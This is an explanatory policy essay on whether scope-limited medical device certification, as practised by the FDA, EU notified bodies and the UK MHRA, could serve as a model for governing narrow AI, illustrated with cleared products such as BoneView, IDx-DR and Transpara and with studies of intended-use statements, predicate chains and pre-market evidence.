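# Scope-limited certification: can medical device regulation serve as a model for governing narrow AI?

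## How medical devices are certified for a stated use

Medical device regulation is the law that governs which instruments, implants, tests and software companies may sell for medical purposes, and on what terms. A company first declares what each device is for, including the condition, patients, users and setting. The regulator, or an inspection body acting under the law, judges the device against that declaration, and the company may sell it only for the declared use. To sell it for a wider use, the company must return with evidence for that use. This arrangement can be called scope-limited certification.

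The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved devices that use artificial intelligence (AI) through this system since 1995. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,247 had been authorised by mid-2025. For each device, the FDA had to decide whether one program, used by certain clinicians on certain patients, worked well enough to sell, not whether AI in general is safe. That record makes the method a candidate for governing narrow AI in other fields, and how well it could work there depends on how its parts work.

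### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends for it. According to FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, the legal definition covers any instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. It also covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body, so long as they do not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, a condition that separates devices from drugs. An image classifier sold to sort holiday photographs is not a device, but the same classifier becomes one if a company sells it to help doctors spot melanoma.

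The FDA divides the maker's declaration into the intended use, which is the device's general purpose, and the indications for use, which name the disease or condition and describe the patients. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. A label that adds "for making incisions in the cornea" gives it a more specialised indication. A salesperson can also create an indication by word of mouth. European and British law use the term "intended purpose" for much the same idea.

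Software can be a medical device on its own. The FDA uses the term "software as a medical device" for a program that serves a medical purpose without being part of medical hardware, such as a fracture detector on a hospital server but not the code inside a pacemaker. The agency also assesses software by function. In *Step 1*, the opening page of an online guide, it asks developers to list every function in a product and check separately whether each is a device, so a single app can contain some functions that are devices and some that are not. Congress has excluded several functions from the definition. FDA training slides list administrative support for a health facility, electronic patient records, and the transfer or display of results without interpretation. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions is also exempt, under conditions that have caused problems.

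### Risk classes and the three US routes to market

The FDA has sorted devices into about 1,700 generic types and assigned each type to one of three classes. The class depends on the intended use, the indications and the risk to the patient or user. According to FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, the legal requirements increase with the class.

| Class | Risk | What the law requires | Usual route to market |
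|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low to moderate | General controls | Mostly exempt from review before sale |
| II | Moderate to high | General and special controls | 510(k), or De Novo for the first of a type |
| III | High | General controls and premarket approval | Premarket approval |

General controls apply to every device. The company must register with the FDA, list its products, follow good manufacturing practice and label truthfully. Special controls, such as a particular kind of test or label warning, are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device.

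Most class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that the company must show its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device of its choice already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If they also share the same technological characteristics, that is enough. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of question about safety and effectiveness, and that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so clearances form chains. The FDA "clears" 510(k) devices and uses "approve" only for class III.

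Premarket approval, which involves no such comparison, applies to devices that support or sustain life, matter greatly in preventing impairment of health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls it the most stringent type of application. The company submits laboratory studies and clinical investigations, and the FDA must find enough valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

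The De Novo route is for devices that are new but not very dangerous. Under the 1976 law, a new device fell into class III automatically unless it was substantially equivalent to an existing type or the FDA reclassified it on petition (Institute of Medicine, *The 510(k) Clearance Process*, 2011). Through De Novo, a company can ask the FDA to place the device in class I or II based on its actual risk. The company must show that general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that probable benefits outweigh probable risks. If the FDA grants the request, it writes a new regulation for the device type, and later products of that type can use the device as their predicate (FDA, *De Novo Classification Request*). If the FDA refuses, the device stays in class III and the company may not sell it.

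Nearly all AI products have taken the comparative route, 510(k). Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, found that 925 of the 952 entries in the FDA's list up to November 2024 came through 510(k), 23 through De Novo and four through premarket approval. The median review took 134 days for 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval.

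### One product from statement to sale

BoneView, a program from the French company Gleamer, looks for fractures on X-rays. Its device type goes back to a De Novo request that the FDA granted in 2018 for a narrower product, OsteoDetect, which finds fractures of one bone at the wrist in adults. In its decision summary (hosted by the consultancy Innolitics), the FDA put this kind of software in class II and wrote special controls that every later product of the type must meet. The maker must test the software alone and show that clinicians like its intended users read images better with it than without it. The label must describe the patients, the users, the compatible imaging equipment and the situations in which the software may fail.

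Gleamer's statement of use for BoneView 1.1-US, which the FDA (2023) cleared, is longer than OsteoDetect's and more exact than the phrase "fracture detection" suggests. The program identifies and highlights fractures in 17 areas of the body, and the statement lists the X-ray views the program accepts for each. Eleven areas, including the ankle and clavicle, cover patients aged two and over. The other six, among them the hip, ribs and spine, are for adults only. Radiologists, and clinicians with authority to diagnose fractures, are to use the program as a "concurrent reading aid" alongside their own look at the image. It is available only on prescription.

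The predicate was BoneView 1.0, the same algorithm cleared only for adults, so the only new thing Gleamer had to show was that the program worked in children and adolescents. Gleamer tested it on examinations from patients aged 2 to 21. For wrists, its sensitivity, the share of examinations with a fracture that it correctly flagged, was 96.5% (136 of 141). Its specificity, the share of examinations without a fracture that it correctly left unmarked, was 77.8% (70 of 90), with false alarms on the other 20.

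Those figures depend on where the company sets the threshold. The program scores each suspicious area and draws a dotted box on the image if the score is above a lower cut-off, or a solid box if it is above a higher one. When only solid boxes were counted on the same wrists, the program caught 127 fractures instead of 136, and false alarms fell from 20 to four. Every detector of this kind has that trade-off, and the maker has to choose a threshold before testing begins.

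Prevalence is the share of the people tested who actually have the condition. It enters neither measure, yet a clinician needs it to know what a flag is worth. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p*, the chance that a flagged patient really has the condition, known as the positive predictive value, is

*Se* × *p* / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)).

Gleamer's test set for young patients held 1,000 examinations with fractures and 1,000 without. At the lower cut-off the program flagged 909 of those with fractures and 179 of those without, so about 84% of its flags were right. At the same error rates, in a clinic where one X-ray in ten shows a fracture, it would flag about 91 patients with fractures and 161 without for every 1,000 examined, and only 36% of its flags would be right. OsteoDetect's published predictive value of 81% likewise comes from a sample in which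 a little under a third of the images showed a fracture, a share worked back from its other figures.

Gleamer compared the results for young patients with those for 8,918 adult radiographs from the earlier application. At the lower cut-off, sensitivity was 90.9% in the young patients and 92.8% in adults, a difference that could be due to chance. At the higher cut-off it was 79.2% and 84.1%, a gap that chance does not easily explain, though specificity was better in the young. The company described the performance as similar, and the FDA accepted the two versions as substantially equivalent. Gleamer did not run a new study with clinicians and relied on the one from the adult application, in which 24 readers judged 480 adult cases with and without the software, at least a month apart. With the software, their sensitivity rose from 64.8% to 75.2% and their specificity from 90.6% to 95.6%.

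According to the FDA's database, the agency received the application on 22 July 2022 and cleared the product on 2 March 2023. From that day Gleamer could sell it for the listed uses, still subject to the general controls, including the duty to report adverse events. When an image falls outside the indications, the software displays "NOT AVAILABLE". Gleamer needs a new 510(k) to add a body part or a new kind of finding, or to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It had no pre-authorised plan for updating the software without one.

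### CE marking and British practice

The European Union has no central agency equivalent to the FDA. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the manufacturer declares the device's intended purpose, determines its class (I, IIa, IIb or III) and gathers clinical evidence that it meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements. For nearly everything above class I, a notified body must then examine the file and the company's quality system and issue a certificate. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them commercial, designated by member states. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, which can then be sold throughout the EU. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

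The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices in the United Kingdom. Great Britain has its own mark, the UKCA mark, but also accepts CE-marked products, and Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which products are worth using, and it may still not recommend a device that can legally be sold.

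BoneView went through both stages. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) lists it as a class IIa product for people aged two and over that detects dislocations, joint effusions and bone lesions as well as fractures. Its American clearance covers only fractures. The same brand name therefore has two declared scopes, and a hospital has to know which one it has bought. NICE allowed BoneView and three competitors into urgent care for two years while the companies collect more evidence, which is needed partly because none of the studies took place in a British urgent care setting. It limited a fifth product, qMSK, to research even though it had a CE mark, because nobody had compared clinicians' readings with and without it.

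### Narrow deployments and general-purpose models

BoneView is narrow in both its task and its model. Gleamer trained it on 44,649 radiographs, and it cannot write a letter or recommend a drug. But a narrow AI deployment is any AI system put to one bounded task, and the model inside need not be narrow. A hospital might set up a large language model, of the kind behind a chatbot, only to summarise discharge notes. That would be a narrow deployment of a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks its deployer never declared. Instructions, filters and the design of the screen would limit what the product does, but the model would keep its wider abilities. The FDA's long list offers little experience of such products. Zapotoczny and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the agency had yet to authorise a device based on a large language model.

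### The case for scope-limited certification

The case for certifying AI the way medical devices are certified is that a regulator can judge one use of a system without being able to judge everything the system might do. A buyer can then rely on the certificate for that use. The argument depends on five conditions, and if any one failed, the regulator's examination would no longer be a reliable guide to what happens to the people the product is used on.

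1. The permitted use can be stated precisely enough that a regulator, a seller and a user can tell what falls inside it and what falls outside.
2. Evidence gathered before sale holds across the whole of that use, including the patients, sites and equipment that did not appear in the tests.
3. The maker can change the product, as AI developers often want to do, without leaving what the regulator certified.
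4. When the product fails in use, somebody finds out, and somebody with the power to correct it does so.
5. People actually use the product within the stated use, and go on doing so as it becomes familiar.

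## What an intended-use statement fixes and what it leaves open

Scope-limited certification needs a statement of permitted use that a regulator, a seller and a user would all interpret the same way. The manufacturer writes the statement, but regulators consider its conduct as well as its paperwork when judging what use it intended.

### Who decides what a product is for

In the United States, section 801.4 of the federal food and drug rules (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*) defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA can establish that intent from label claims, advertising, what the company's representatives say or write, and how the company designs and distributes the product, so a sales pitch can extend the intended use beyond what the label states. Under the text as amended in 2021, the FDA cannot find a new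 intended use solely because a company knows that health care providers use its device that way.

Article 2(12) of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), bases the intended purpose on material the manufacturer supplies: the label, the instructions, sales and promotional material, and the clinical evaluation, which sets out the clinical evidence for the device. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works from a similar definition, and its *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) explains that the agency reads this material as an objective observer would.

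According to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), the FDA typically relies on the application itself, especially the draft labelling, for evidence of intended use before a product is marketed, and can draw on a much wider range of evidence afterwards. The reviewer therefore certifies a written scope, though the company's later behaviour can widen it in law.

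A product's class and the evidence it needs both depend on its intended-use statement. According to NHS guidance for developers, a company that rewrites the statement has to go back to the approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, which may reassess the documentation.

### What a full statement contains

The European definition does not list what a complete statement should contain. Manufacturers can turn to international standards for that, above all ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *How AI should be used in radiology*, took six items from these standards.

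- **Medical indication:** the condition that the product helps to detect, monitor or treat.
- **Body part:** the part of the body or type of tissue.
- **Patient population:** the patients, by age, health or condition.
- **User profile:** the user's role, education and training.
- **Use environment:** the clinical setting, such as a screening programme or an emergency department, and the equipment the product needs.
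- **Operating principle:** what goes into the software, what it computes, what comes out, and what the user should do with the result.

The last item is the easiest to underrate. Two programs may look for the same disease on the same scan, but one may move urgent cases to the top of a list while the other helps a doctor reach a diagnosis. The two programs need different evidence, and a hospital that confused them could harm patients.

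### The retinopathy test, clause by clause

In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician reading the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. The indications in the FDA decision summary, which Innolitics hosts as *IDx-DR*, are only two sentences long, and nearly every word narrows the intended use.

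The users are "health care providers", who need not be eye specialists. The FDA describes the labelling as meant for primary care clinics. The patients are adults with a diagnosis of diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. There is a separate warning against using the program to diagnose diabetes.

The target is "more than mild" retinopathy. In the company's trial this meant level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema). Patients below that threshold count as negative, so a negative result does not mean that the retina is healthy. The label also warns that the program does not screen for glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk.

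The second sentence of the indications restricts the program to one camera, the Topcon NW400. The clinic takes two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and the other on the macula. The label rules out poor-quality, scanned and black-and-white images.

ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) gives the wording of the device's two permitted results: "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". If the photographs are too poor, the device gives neither result and prompts the operator to try again. Each result includes the doctor's next step, and the device does not give a probability or list other findings.

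The statement was exact enough for IDx to design a trial that matched it. The trial enrolled 900 people aged 22 or over at ten primary care sites, all with diabetes but no visual symptoms or earlier retinopathy diagnosis. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The system had to reach 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and it achieved 87.4% and 89.5%.

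Even this statement needed further detail. "Adults" was ambiguous because the FDA counts anyone under 22 as a paediatric patient when it reviews devices, while most clinics would treat a 19-year-old as an adult. The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the program as LumineticsCore, and the current label, *Indications for Use*, specifies "22 years of age or older". It also excludes patients who are pregnant, who report blurred vision or floaters, or who have had laser treatment, injections or surgery for the retina. The software can reject a blurred photograph, but a photograph cannot show that a patient is pregnant or has noticed floaters, so those exclusions work only if the clinic's staff ask about them.

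Digital Diagnostics kept the same indications when the FDA cleared version 2.3 in June 2022, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. A later product, EyeArt, follows the same pattern in the FDA's *Indications for Use*, with its own list of cameras and a second, more severe category of disease to detect.

At the other extreme is a statement that van Leeuwen and colleagues quote without naming the company: "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities." It conveys roughly what the software does but none of the other five items. A reader can't tell which patients or body parts the software is intended for, or whether a radiologist or a triage nurse should act on the result.

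### How complete the statements are in practice

Van Leeuwen and colleagues wanted to know which kind of statement was typical. In March 2022 they asked 87 companies with CE-marked AI products on AIforRadiology.com, a public catalogue, for their intended-use statements. With later additions, the catalogue held 203 products. They received 157 statements and, after removing duplicates and discontinued products, analysed 139. Three of the researchers scored the same 30 statements to agree on definitions, then divided up the rest. They counted an item as present even when the wording was unclear.

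Only seven statements contained all six items, and 78 contained three or fewer. The rarest items were the setting in which the product may be used, given in 24 statements, and the patient population, given in 29. The table groups the products by whether they were certified under the Medical Device Regulation or the older directive it replaced.

| Item in the statement | All products (139) | Old directive, class I (52) | Old directive, class IIa (55) | New regulation, classes IIa and IIb (32) |
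|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical indication | 64% | 87% | 49% | 53% |
| Body part | 83% | 88% | 76% | 84% |
| Patient population | 21% | 15% | 20% | 31% |
| User profile | 58% | 60% | 49% | 72% |
| Use environment | 17% | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Operating principle | 83% | 88% | 85% | 72% |

Products certified under the new regulation more often had a stated user and patient group, though more than two-thirds still had no stated patient group. There were few of these products, and their intended-use statements were less likely than the older ones to explain how the product works.

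Thirteen of the 56 statements with disclaimers also contradicted themselves, because the disclaimer conflicted with the product's own claim. The manufacturer of one chest X-ray tool claimed that the tool lists suspected findings and shows where they are, but the same statement ruled out using it as a diagnostic device or to help plan a patient's care. Those seem to be the only uses a clinician would have for a list of suspected findings.

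The study's one important weakness is that the companies chose what to send. Some may have sent a shortened version, so the files that notified bodies examined could be more complete. That would reassure a regulator somewhat but would do little for a radiologist, who seldom sees those files. Van Leeuwen and colleagues note that manufacturers rarely publish their intended-use statements.

American statements are easier to check because the FDA publishes them. In their 2026 review, Zapotoczny and colleagues looked for the patient's age in 948 of them and found none in 565 (60%). Another 224 used broad terms such as "adult patients" or "all ages", and only 22 gave a lower and an upper limit in numbers. None of the 102 devices labelled for all ages, or for adults and children in general, listed a registered clinical trial that could show whether children had taken part. The researchers partly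 blame American labelling regulations for devices, which, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions on age.

The retinopathy test shows that a permitted use can be stated precisely. The two counts show that many regulators and notified bodies have nevertheless certified products whose available statements do not tell a user which patients the products are for.

### Where the software fits into a doctor's reading

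Operating principle is where American practice is most exact. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, examined 140 FDA clearances between January 2016 and October 2023 for AI that helps to interpret medical images. They covered 104 products, which the researchers sorted into five types by their place in the work:

- **Triage** software flags a suspicious scan so that a clinician reads it sooner. It does not mark the image.
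- **Detection** software marks suspicious areas while the clinician reads.
- **Diagnosis** software gives a score or category without marking lesions across the scan.
- **Combined detection and diagnosis** software does both.
- **Autonomous** software interprets the image without a clinician. The only products of this type were for diabetic retinopathy.

Triage accounted for 59% of the products and detection for 19%. The type restricts what the software may display and affects how much the manufacturer has to prove. The core study for triage software tests the program alone, without the comparison of clinicians' readings that the FDA requires for fracture detectors such as BoneView.

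The mix of types varies sharply by disease. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools, while the 14 for breast cancer included every type except the autonomous one. A radiologist who uses both would have to remember that a mark or score from a breast cancer product might support a diagnosis, while a flag for bleeding only changes the order of the queue.

An intended-use statement can clearly distinguish triage from diagnosis, but how the software is used depends on what a doctor does with its output. A hurried doctor can easily take the absence of a flag to mean that the scan is clear. The FDA has already had to remind clinicians that triage software for strokes cannot rule out a blocked artery.

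### Why manufacturers might prefer a vague scope

Better drafting may not be the answer, because manufacturers have reasons to be vague. Leaving out the patient group lets a company offer its product to every hospital, and a disclaimer lets it advertise help with diagnosis while leaving responsibility with the doctor. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that radiologists may be liable if they misuse a product and a patient is harmed, so they share the risk when a statement is too vague to show what counts as misuse.

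Commercial pressure also works against technical limits. In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop with companies, clinicians and regulators (*Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*). Participants thought disclaimers were too weak and wanted software that blocks uses outside its scope. But they also worried that such blocks would put users off and that patients would turn to general-purpose AI models without these limits.

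The MHRA's 2023 guidance discourages vague intended-use statements. If a manufacturer does not fully define the patient population, the agency assumes the largest one possible, and the manufacturer must show that the product is safe and effective for all of it. A manufacturer with limited evidence is therefore better off specifying a narrow population and expanding it later.

The guidance illustrates this with an imaginary retinopathy product. Its manufacturer first describes it as monitoring disease progression in "patients with diabetes" and alerting users when to refer them, but the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The MHRA's rewritten version limits the product to early-stage disease in that group, to optometrists trained in the software, and to one make of scanner running either of two named versions of its operating system. It also commits the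 manufacturer to a minimum sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 88%. In general, the agency asks whether the manufacturer could run a trial of what it claims. "Emphasis of abnormalities" would fail this test because it doesn't specify which abnormalities the trial should count, or in which patients.

This is a good reply, but it works only if somebody compares the statement with the evidence. In Britain, manufacturers register class I devices without any such check, as members of the expert committee behind the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) observed. The AI Airlock is the agency's programme for testing its rules on real AI products. The committee members suggested publishing each statement alongside the registration, so that buyers and competitors could at least read it.

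Outside inspection has not reliably produced complete statements either. Under the old European directive, notified bodies examined class IIa products but not class I ones. Yet the class I statements in van Leeuwen's sample were more likely to give the medical indication and the user, and only slightly less likely to give the patient group. The sample consists of whatever the companies sent, so it cannot show what inspectors asked for, but it does suggest that a product can pass inspection without giving users a complete statement.

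### Proposals for a standard label

Another remedy is to standardize the form of the statement, so that missing items are easy to see. Gerke (2023), in *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, found that the United States had no labelling standard for AI devices. The FDA had set requirements for a few, case by case, and even most of those lacked important details such as the sex and race of the people in the data sets. She proposes that every label include eleven kinds of information, among them the indications for use, details of the data, the product's limitations, and privacy and security. The label would resemble the nutrition panel on packaged food and would update automatically for software that keeps learning.

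Zapotoczny and colleagues propose a smaller change, adding a structured field for age to the FDA's records. The field would not stop a company from writing "all ages", but it would let a children's hospital search for products with evidence in children. They also want the FDA to require, or at least strongly encourage, companies that choose "all ages" to report how the product performs in children.

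*From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI in cardiovascular medicine, describes a webcast on labelling AI heart devices that the FDA convened in January 2026. Researchers there presented prototype labels and 12 elements that patients need, and reported that explaining points such as regulatory approval and performance raised patients' trust by 14% to 19%. Trust is an odd measure of success for a label whose main purpose is to show when not to use a product. A better test would be whether clinicians who had read the label could identify the patients it excludes.

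### Products that write text

A standard form is easiest to fill in for software with few possible answers. IDx-DR has two, and the FDA could review the wording of both. A program built on a large language model can produce sentences that its manufacturer never saw, and a few words may determine whether a sentence is information or a diagnosis. Participants in the MHRA's workshop thought that "You have this disease" would probably make a product a medical device, while "You may have this disease" would not. The agency's 2026 report includes a harder case. Telling a user that she appears to have iron deficiency anaemia is more clearly a diagnosis than pointing out a low haemoglobin value, but either could lead her to see a doctor or buy supplements.

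The wording of a manufacturer's claims does not fully settle a product's intended purpose. Workshop participants gave weight to particular terms and disclaimers when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but when shown a concrete product, with its functions and clinical context, they relied much more on what it actually did. The MHRA's report acknowledges that its 2023 guidance largely assumes a stable product with clear boundaries, and recommends updating it to cover adaptive systems.

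## Whether pre-market evidence holds across the stated use

A precise statement of use identifies the patients a product is for, but it does not show that the product works for all of them. When the FDA authorised the retinopathy program IDx-DR, the authorisation covered adults with diabetes at any American clinic with the right camera, while the evidence came from 900 people at ten sites. Every certificate extends its evidence in this way, and the second condition for scope-limited certification is that the evidence still holds when extended. For nearly all AI devices, part of the support comes from another product, the predicate that the company names in its 510(k) application.

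### How the FDA compares a device with its predicate

FDA reviewers use a fixed series of questions to decide whether a new device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), which defends the 510(k) route, sets out these questions. Reviewers usually ask for test results only near the end, once they have accepted that the two devices share an intended use and that any new technology raises no new kind of safety question. Until then, a written description is normally enough.

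The closer a product is to its predicate, the less the company has to prove. Shapiro reported that the FDA asked for clinical data in fewer than one in ten of the 510(k) applications that its main device office reviewed, which excludes imaging devices because they had their own office. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a company breaks labelling law if it presents a 510(k) clearance as "official approval" of its device.

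Much depends on how broadly reviewers define the intended use. In a case that Shapiro recounts, Cytori Therapeutics wanted to sell devices that extract stem cells from fat, and named devices that harvest cells from blood and bone marrow as predicates. Cytori described the purpose of all these devices as extracting cells from tissue. The FDA decided that extracting cells from fat and from blood were different uses, and in 2013 a federal appeals court deferred to the agency. Five years later the FDA took a much broader view of intended use when it reviewed a program that looks for breast cancer.

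### From wrist fractures to mammograms

Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, marks suspicious areas on screening mammograms and scores the likelihood of cancer. Its predicate for FDA clearance in 2018 was OsteoDetect, which finds fractures of one bone at the wrist. According to Innolitics' *Transpara* page, ScreenPoint argued that both programs help clinicians find and characterise abnormalities on images and work alongside the clinician's own reading. The company acknowledged that the disease, images and patients differed, but maintained that this raised no new questions about safety. The FDA agreed. The regulation it had written for OsteoDetect covers "fracture, lesions, or other disease-specific findings" on medical images, so authorising software for one bone in adults had created a category that software for almost any disease could join.

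This pairing is less worrying than it looks, because ScreenPoint tested its program on mammograms, not wrist X-rays. It borrowed from OsteoDetect a study design and the FDA's judgement that such a program belongs in class II. Fourteen American radiologists read 240 mammograms from two centres twice, once with the program and once without, at least a month apart. With the program, their average area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.866 to 0.886. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

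Companies reuse data between versions of their own products. According to Innolitics' *Transpara* entry for December 2019, ScreenPoint obtained clearance for version 1.5 without a new study of radiologists, relying on the 2018 study and on tests of the software alone. The 2018 study used mammograms from two manufacturers' machines, while the new tests covered five manufacturers, so the evidence that the program helps radiologists came from an older version and fewer makes of machine. When ScreenPoint moved to 3D mammography in 2020, it ran another reader study, with 18 radiologists and 240 examinations, as Innolitics records. By contrast, Gleamer extended BoneView to children based on a reader study in adults. In these examples, companies ran a new study with clinicians for a new kind of image, but not for a new group of patients or make of machine.

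A chain of comparisons can also lower the standard gradually, because each product only has to match the one before it. The FDA cleared BoneView for young patients even though, at the higher cut-off, the software found a smaller share of fractures in them than in adults. A competitor that named that version as its predicate might only have to match the lower figure.

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the predicates of 98 programs for triage, detection and diagnosis that the FDA had cleared by October 2023. The 67 triage programs all descend from one product, and none had a function that didn't match its predicate's. The 25 programs that help with diagnosis descend from either OsteoDetect or QuantX, a program for breast lesions, and some of them do have a different function from their predicate. A program for coronary artery disease on heart ultrasound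 has a breast ultrasound program as its predicate, and one for collapsed lungs has BoneView. Only four of OsteoDetect's descendants look for fractures.

The pattern extends beyond this group. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, a 2023 review of predicate networks, found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 started from a predicate without AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 came through 510(k), and the study identified the main predicate for 155. The predicates were recent, with a median of 2.2 years on the market, but 50 of the 141 different ones had no AI. All but four had also reached the market through 510(k). The FDA's direct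 weighing of benefits and risks, as in a De Novo review, therefore usually took place earlier in the chain of predicates.

It is difficult to stop a flawed device from serving as a predicate, the earlier device to which a new one is compared. According to FindLaw's *FDA action on a premarket notification*, a company may not use a predicate that the FDA has taken off the market or that a court has found to be misbranded. But Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, point out that a device can still be a predicate after its maker voluntarily recalls it, and makers start almost all recalls.

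### What companies tested, and on whom

Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public information on all 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024. Companies had reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and stated that they had done none for 218 (24%). For the other 180, the researchers could not tell whether a study had been done.

A company can use existing data, such as stored scans, for a clinical performance study. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective studies of this kind. Another 41 were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data, and 12 were randomised trials. The summaries gave no design for the remaining 259. Only 145 of the 505 included separate information for men and women, and 117 for age groups. So for most of the tested devices, a hospital cannot find out from the FDA's website whether the software works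 as well for an 80-year-old as for a 40-year-old.

Almarie and colleagues found that 73 of the 168 summaries in the 2024 group (43.5%) reported the patients' sex and 26 (15.5%) reported their race or ethnicity. Only 49 gave both sensitivity and specificity. In Youssef and colleagues' older sample, 56 of 98 summaries did not explain how the company had established the right answers for its test images, which an outsider needs to know to interpret an accuracy figure.

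These counts are strong evidence of what buyers can check but weaker evidence of what the FDA knew, because a public summary is much shorter than the application. The special controls for detection and diagnosis software of OsteoDetect's type require a test set that represents the typical patient population, with enough cases from important subgroups to measure performance in each. The reviewers may therefore have seen subgroup results that the public did not. Those results would support the FDA's decision, but a rural hospital would still have no way to compare its own patients with those in the test.

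The most quoted figure concerns a different question, whether patients fare better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025. The total has since reached about 1,600, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The researchers collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, searched for publications, and recorded what each trial set out to measure. They counted an outcome as patient-centred if the trial's main measure was, for example, death, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life or the ability to manage daily activities.

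Thirty-four devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three (0.2%) had a trial with a patient-centred main outcome. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. Radiology, with 1,059 devices, had three trials.

The true numbers are probably higher, because not every study is in the register and not every summary gives the registration number. Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective or randomised studies among a smaller, earlier set of devices, compared with the 34 trials here. But even if there were ten times as many outcome trials, they would cover only about 2% of the devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not include devices without AI for comparison, so their count cannot show that AI devices are worse in this respect than other medical devices.

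A lack of outcome trials also doesn't show that a device fails within its declared scope. Gleamer claimed that BoneView helps clinicians find fractures, not that patients recover faster, and a reader study is a fair test of that claim. The figure is a better argument against treating clearance as proof of medical benefit.

The results on who took part are more relevant to the second condition. Of the 34 trials, 23 ran only in the United States, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer, and nine reported results for any subgroup. Five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. If the label covers all adults despite such an exclusion, the device is certified for people the researchers deliberately left out. The label can avoid this problem by repeating the exclusion, as the current label for IDx-DR's successor does.

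### Why the population belongs in the scope

As the BoneView figures showed, a smaller share of alerts is correct where a condition is rarer. One statement of use can cover settings with very different prevalence, so even a program with 90% sensitivity and specificity in all of them would have a larger share of false alerts in some than in others.

Among 1,000 patients in a clinic where 10% have the disease, the program flags 90 of the 100 who have it. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 900 who do not, also 90, so half of its 180 alerts are correct. Among 1,000 patients in a screening programme where 1% have the disease, it flags nine of the ten who have it and 99 of the 990 who do not, so only nine of its 108 alerts, about 8%, are correct. The table also includes a test set in which half the patients have the disease, like the one Gleamer used for children and adolescents.

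| Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8% |

In the screening programme, doctors would follow up 12 alerts for each patient they found, so about 8% of alerts would be correct. Of the 892 clear results, 891 would be correct, but a program that declared everyone healthy would be right for 990 of every 1,000 people. A company could accurately quote either the 90% or the 8% for the same software.

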